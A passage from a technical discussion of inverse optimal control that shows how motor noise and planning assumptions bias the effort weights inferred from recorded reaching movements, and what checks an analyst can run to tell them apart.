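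These results apply to finite sets of states and actions, and concern guarantees over a very wide range of possible rewards. Most inverse optimal control builds the cost from a short list of features, which may exclude the rewards that produce the worst case. When the cost contains only accuracy and effort, for example, assuming σ = 0.49 instead of 0.5 gives an effort weight of 0.26, which is a small error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may help, provided the true reward remains among the candidates. The worst case is more relevant to analysts who represent the cost with a neural network, because such a cost can assign arbitrary values to individual outcomes.

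Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best and for measuring error as the distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards lead to opposite behaviour. Distance is a sensible measure for a clinician, who wants to know the parameter itself. For a robot designer, the cost of the resulting movement is more informative, and in the one-step reach a 100 per cent error in the effort weight raises that cost by only 4 to 11 per cent.

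More demonstrations do not solve the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses experts who behave optimally for a reward close to the true one, such as people who are slightly mistaken about the task. With more demonstrations, the learned reward converges to the one that explains their behaviour, so it transfers only as well as the experts do. In the reach, the corresponding cost has an effort weight of 0.5.

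Noise can also mislead a robot that asks for more demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, propose that a robot should check how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Low variation suggests that the person controlled the feature carefully, while high variation suggests that the demonstrations contain too little information about it, so the robot asks for more. This is safer than concluding that the person doesn't care about the feature. But someone with shaky hands might vary widely in the feature they care about most, and would do so again in any new demonstrations. Comparing the variation with the person's measured noise would help the robot avoid pointless requests.

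### Checks an analyst can run

A noise-free fit to the σ = 0.5 reaches predicts the right average but no scatter, whereas the recorded reaches have a standard deviation of 0.333. Adding the measured noise after planning makes both the average and the spread match, even though the fitted weight of 0.5 is wrong. The analyst should therefore also simulate a demonstrator who plans for the noise. With the same weight, this demonstrator reaches 0.571 on average instead of the recorded 0.667, and about 50 recorded reaches are enough to make that gap twice the standard error.

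The mismatch shows that the weight and the planning assumption are incompatible, but not which is wrong. A person who ignores their own noise and has a true effort weight of 0.5 would produce the same recordings. Finding out which is wrong requires changing the conditions.

Fitting reaches recorded at a second noise level can show whether a person plans for noise. If they do, noise-free fits at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5 give effort weights of 0.34 and 0.50. A straight line through these weights, plotted against σ², reaches the true weight of 0.25 at zero noise. With 100 reaches at each level, the standard error of this extrapolated weight is about 0.08. If the person ignores noise, both fits give the same weight. The fits also agree if the person has not yet adapted to the new noise level, so participants need practice before the second recording.

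An experimenter who can't change a patient's noise may be able to change the score for hitting the target. The ratio (1 − u)/u equals r/q + σ², where q is the importance of accuracy and σ is the noise the person plans for. The ratio is 0.5 at q = 1 and 0.3125 at q = 4. The difference, 0.1875, is three-quarters of r, so r = 0.25 and σ² = 0.25. The analyst needs no separate measurement of noise, but has to assume that quadrupling the points makes accuracy four times as important to the person.

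An analyst using an optimality-condition method should repeat the fit with a different weight fixed each time, and with the filter's cut-off halved and doubled. If the ratio of the weights changes much, recording noise or filtering is affecting it. But stable results don't rule out an effect of anticipated muscle noise. For example, if a joystick logs the command of 0.667 exactly, every normalisation gives an effort weight of 0.5, whether or not anticipated muscle noise contributes to it.
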